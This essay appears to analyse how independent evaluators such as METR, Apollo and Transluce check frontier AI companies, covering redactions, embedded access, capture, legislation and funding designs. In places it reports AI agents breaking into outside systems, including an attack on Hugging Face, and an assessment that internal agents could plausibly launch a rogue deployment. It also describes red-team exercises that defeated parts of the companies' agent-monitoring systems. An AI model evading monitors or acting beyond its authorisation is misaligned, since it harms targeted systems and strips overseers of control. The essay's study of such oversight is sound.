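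METR agreed in all these reviews that the risk was low. If it was low, an honest reviewer and a lenient one would have reached the same verdict, so the verdicts are weak evidence of METR's independence. Its criticism is better evidence, because a reviewer who wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to volunteer it. Still, a reader who looks only for a pass or a fail will miss that criticism, and a pass that rests on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model.

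METR has also tested companies' safeguards directly instead of reading what the companies wrote about them. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring the company's internal AI agents. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise that it ran at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. These exercises are close to backchecks, except that the company knows about them in advance.

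### A review that companies could leave unnoticed

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and let it read the models' *chains of thought*, the reasoning they write out before they act. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very robust against the companies' countermeasures.

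The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. But until a company had approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers of METR's report cannot tell whether any did. Suppose ten companies join such a review, and the three with poor safeguards withdraw when the questions become awkward. The public then reads a reassuring report on seven companies and never hears about the other three.

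METR acknowledges that needing good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions, including the offer of a silent exit. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons has some merit, given how China pressed the World Bank over its rank in *Doing Business*. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability.

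### Just under two

In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

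Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but sounded more certain than the private text. Choosing that wording was a little like choosing the more convenient of two accepted statistical methods. Outsiders learned of the difference only because METR had seen both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

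On the same day, METR published its own measurement of how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

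METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. When METR included models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one. METR suggested that the difference arose because either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

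METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

To its credit, Anthropic did not block METR's unwelcome conclusion, but other experts cannot check how METR reached it. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's reading of it, as lenders trusted Eurostat's reading of the Greek accounts, although Eurostat had a legal right to inspect those accounts.

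### Reasons for withholding evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, while other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic said the November redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a stronger reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, since anyone who worries that AI is progressing too fast should not want a company to publish how it sped up its own work.

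The information a company would most like to hide may also be commercially sensitive. If the company decides case by case what to redact, outsiders can't tell whether it was mainly protecting its business or mainly hiding something unfavorable. A list of permitted redactions, fixed before the evaluator starts work, reduces this problem in the same way as choosing a statistical method before collecting the data.

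Anthropic has since moved in this direction. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes terms the company announced in October 2026. Under them, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified. Anthropic had broader rights over the November assessment, presumably because the work had begun in August under an older agreement.

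Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the final decision to an arbitration authority, which could order the company to hand over evidence or accept a substitute. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar process, in which researchers must show that they need the platform data they ask for, and the platform may propose other data instead. Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding what the evaluator needs. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shorter statement of the result and its limits.

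### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators working inside the company "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on other leading AI companies to do the same. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise that month. Both companies were under pressure after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

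The case for such access is that an evaluator who sees only the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger then depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can see only from inside the company.

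The company also has data that nobody else can collect. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Waymo, which operates self-driving cars. Researchers with access to Waymo's mileage records could relate crashes to 7.14 million miles driven, which they could not do with public crash databases. But Waymo's involvement made transparent methods and independent replication more important.

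In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk teams, and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites a warning from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

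OpenAI's version followed on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

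| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages it | Freely only with those OpenAI has approved | Not stated |
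| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The main reason for an evaluator to work inside a company is to examine what happens before release, so the ban on publishing results about internal models removes much of the benefit. Transluce can still give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. The final appeal therefore stays within OpenAI's organization.

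Apollo's rule about employees has a defensible purpose, since an evaluator should not publish office rumours. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over which of its employees' statements reach the public. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes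 that it does not meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like".

### Capture without a fee

Closer access may also make an evaluator easier to capture. Gyges (2026) answers the question *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

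Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

The charge that METR is too close to the company to criticize it fits less well with METR's reviews. In May it had already found one of Anthropic's conclusions inadequately supported, and in November, two months after Gyges published his article, it reported that the July models might have crossed a warning threshold. But METR's admissions about the four-company report show that wanting good relations can influence an evaluator's smaller decisions, even if it does not change the conclusions.

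Anthropic probably influences METR more through access to its models than through money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it hardly needs a fee from Anthropic. In the supervisor model, the company's influence lies mostly in *L*, the supervisor's loss from an unfavourable report, which for METR could mean losing that access. METR limits this loss by working with several companies. A company that expelled METR would also face questions about why. A silent exit avoids those questions, which makes it a more serious weakness than it may seem.

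Capture can also come through shared beliefs. Few people have the skills to evaluate advanced AI, and many of them have worked for the companies or move in the same circles. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could produce a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers worry about the same risks and overlook others. Rules about fees or shareholdings would not prevent this, but choosing more varied evaluators might.

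Goodfire has a more conventional conflict of interest. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings may still be useful, but the public should not treat a company that OpenAI might buy as an independent auditor of OpenAI.

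### What the law requires

Amodei's and Altman's commitments are promises, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. American legislators have begun to regulate *independent verification organizations*, outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the following laws and bills as of October 2026.

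| Measure | Status | Outside evaluation of AI companies | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Compulsory every year for large developers, from 2028 | Not specified |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Voluntary | State Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | No duty, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
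| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five evaluators | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, April 2026 | None, only a study of the idea | – |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Voluntary | State attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice a year for the most advanced models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body |
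| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Compulsory twice a year for very large developers | Department of Commerce |

Of the enacted laws, only the Illinois law requires an AI company to undergo an outside audit. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but the law apparently names no body to approve them. If each company can hire its own auditor, the result may resemble Gujarat's audit market before the reform, when auditors were also subject to independence rules.

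Under California's SB 813, by contrast, an evaluator that wants official recognition must show the state its expertise, independence and methods, but no company has to use one. Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This could attract companies that would otherwise avoid review, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them, so how well this works depends heavily on how carefully Connecticut chooses its five evaluators.

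The federal discussion draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Such protection could have helped Andreas Georgiou when a former colleague sued him for slander in Greece, but it would also protect careless evaluators. The draft would override some state AI laws too. If the Illinois law were among them, its audit requirement could end before the first audit took place.

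AI companies also try to shape the standard by which governments will judge them. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An evaluator could follow this standard perfectly and still have no way to stop a model whose dangers are serious but not yet imminent. A company may reasonably argue for the law it prefers, and Congress is free to ignore the proposal.

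Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents don't settle whether it complies or if the model may pose serious risks across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model and fine a company that refuses. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice that commits them to using independent outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves, for their riskiest models. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

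### Designs that separate the payer from the evaluator

Where a company does pay its evaluator, Kalkar and colleagues fear a repeat of what happened to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank denied the top rating by one agency could go to another, and investors bought risky mortgage securities that carried the highest ratings.

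Several existing institutions separate the payer from the evaluator, at least in part.

- American public companies must pay a fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of auditors. This is a good precedent for collecting money by law, but the companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves.
- Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and only the first arrangement keeps the choice out of the firm's hands.
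- Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts for six years. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on it for more when the money runs out.
- The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its money jointly from the US government and the motor industry. Separate committees, independent of both, choose and review the research.

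Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for AI evaluations. Companies would pay fees based on how much evaluation they need and how difficult it is. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign them to companies and pay them. Part of the money would be reserved for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block a repeat. The oversight body would re-examine a random selection of evaluations, along with the most important ones and any that drew credible complaints. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess, which would seem to exclude an arrangement like Goodfire's.

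This design is close to the Gujarat reform, with its central fund, assigned auditors and random backchecks. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations in the evaluation business, which would gain if evaluations were compulsory, but the evidence from Gujarat does not depend on them. Their design has no bonus for accuracy. Adding one would be hard because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about a model's risk, whereas a backchecker can measure a chimney's smoke again.

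The fund would most help evaluators who now depend on fees. METR avoids this dependence by raising money elsewhere, but it still needs the companies' permission to see their models. An evaluator assigned and paid by the fund would have the same problem if the company could refuse it access or remove most of its evidence. Compulsory funding would therefore have to come with compulsory access and an outside authority to settle disputes over redactions. Illinois has until 2028 to decide how much of this its auditors will get.
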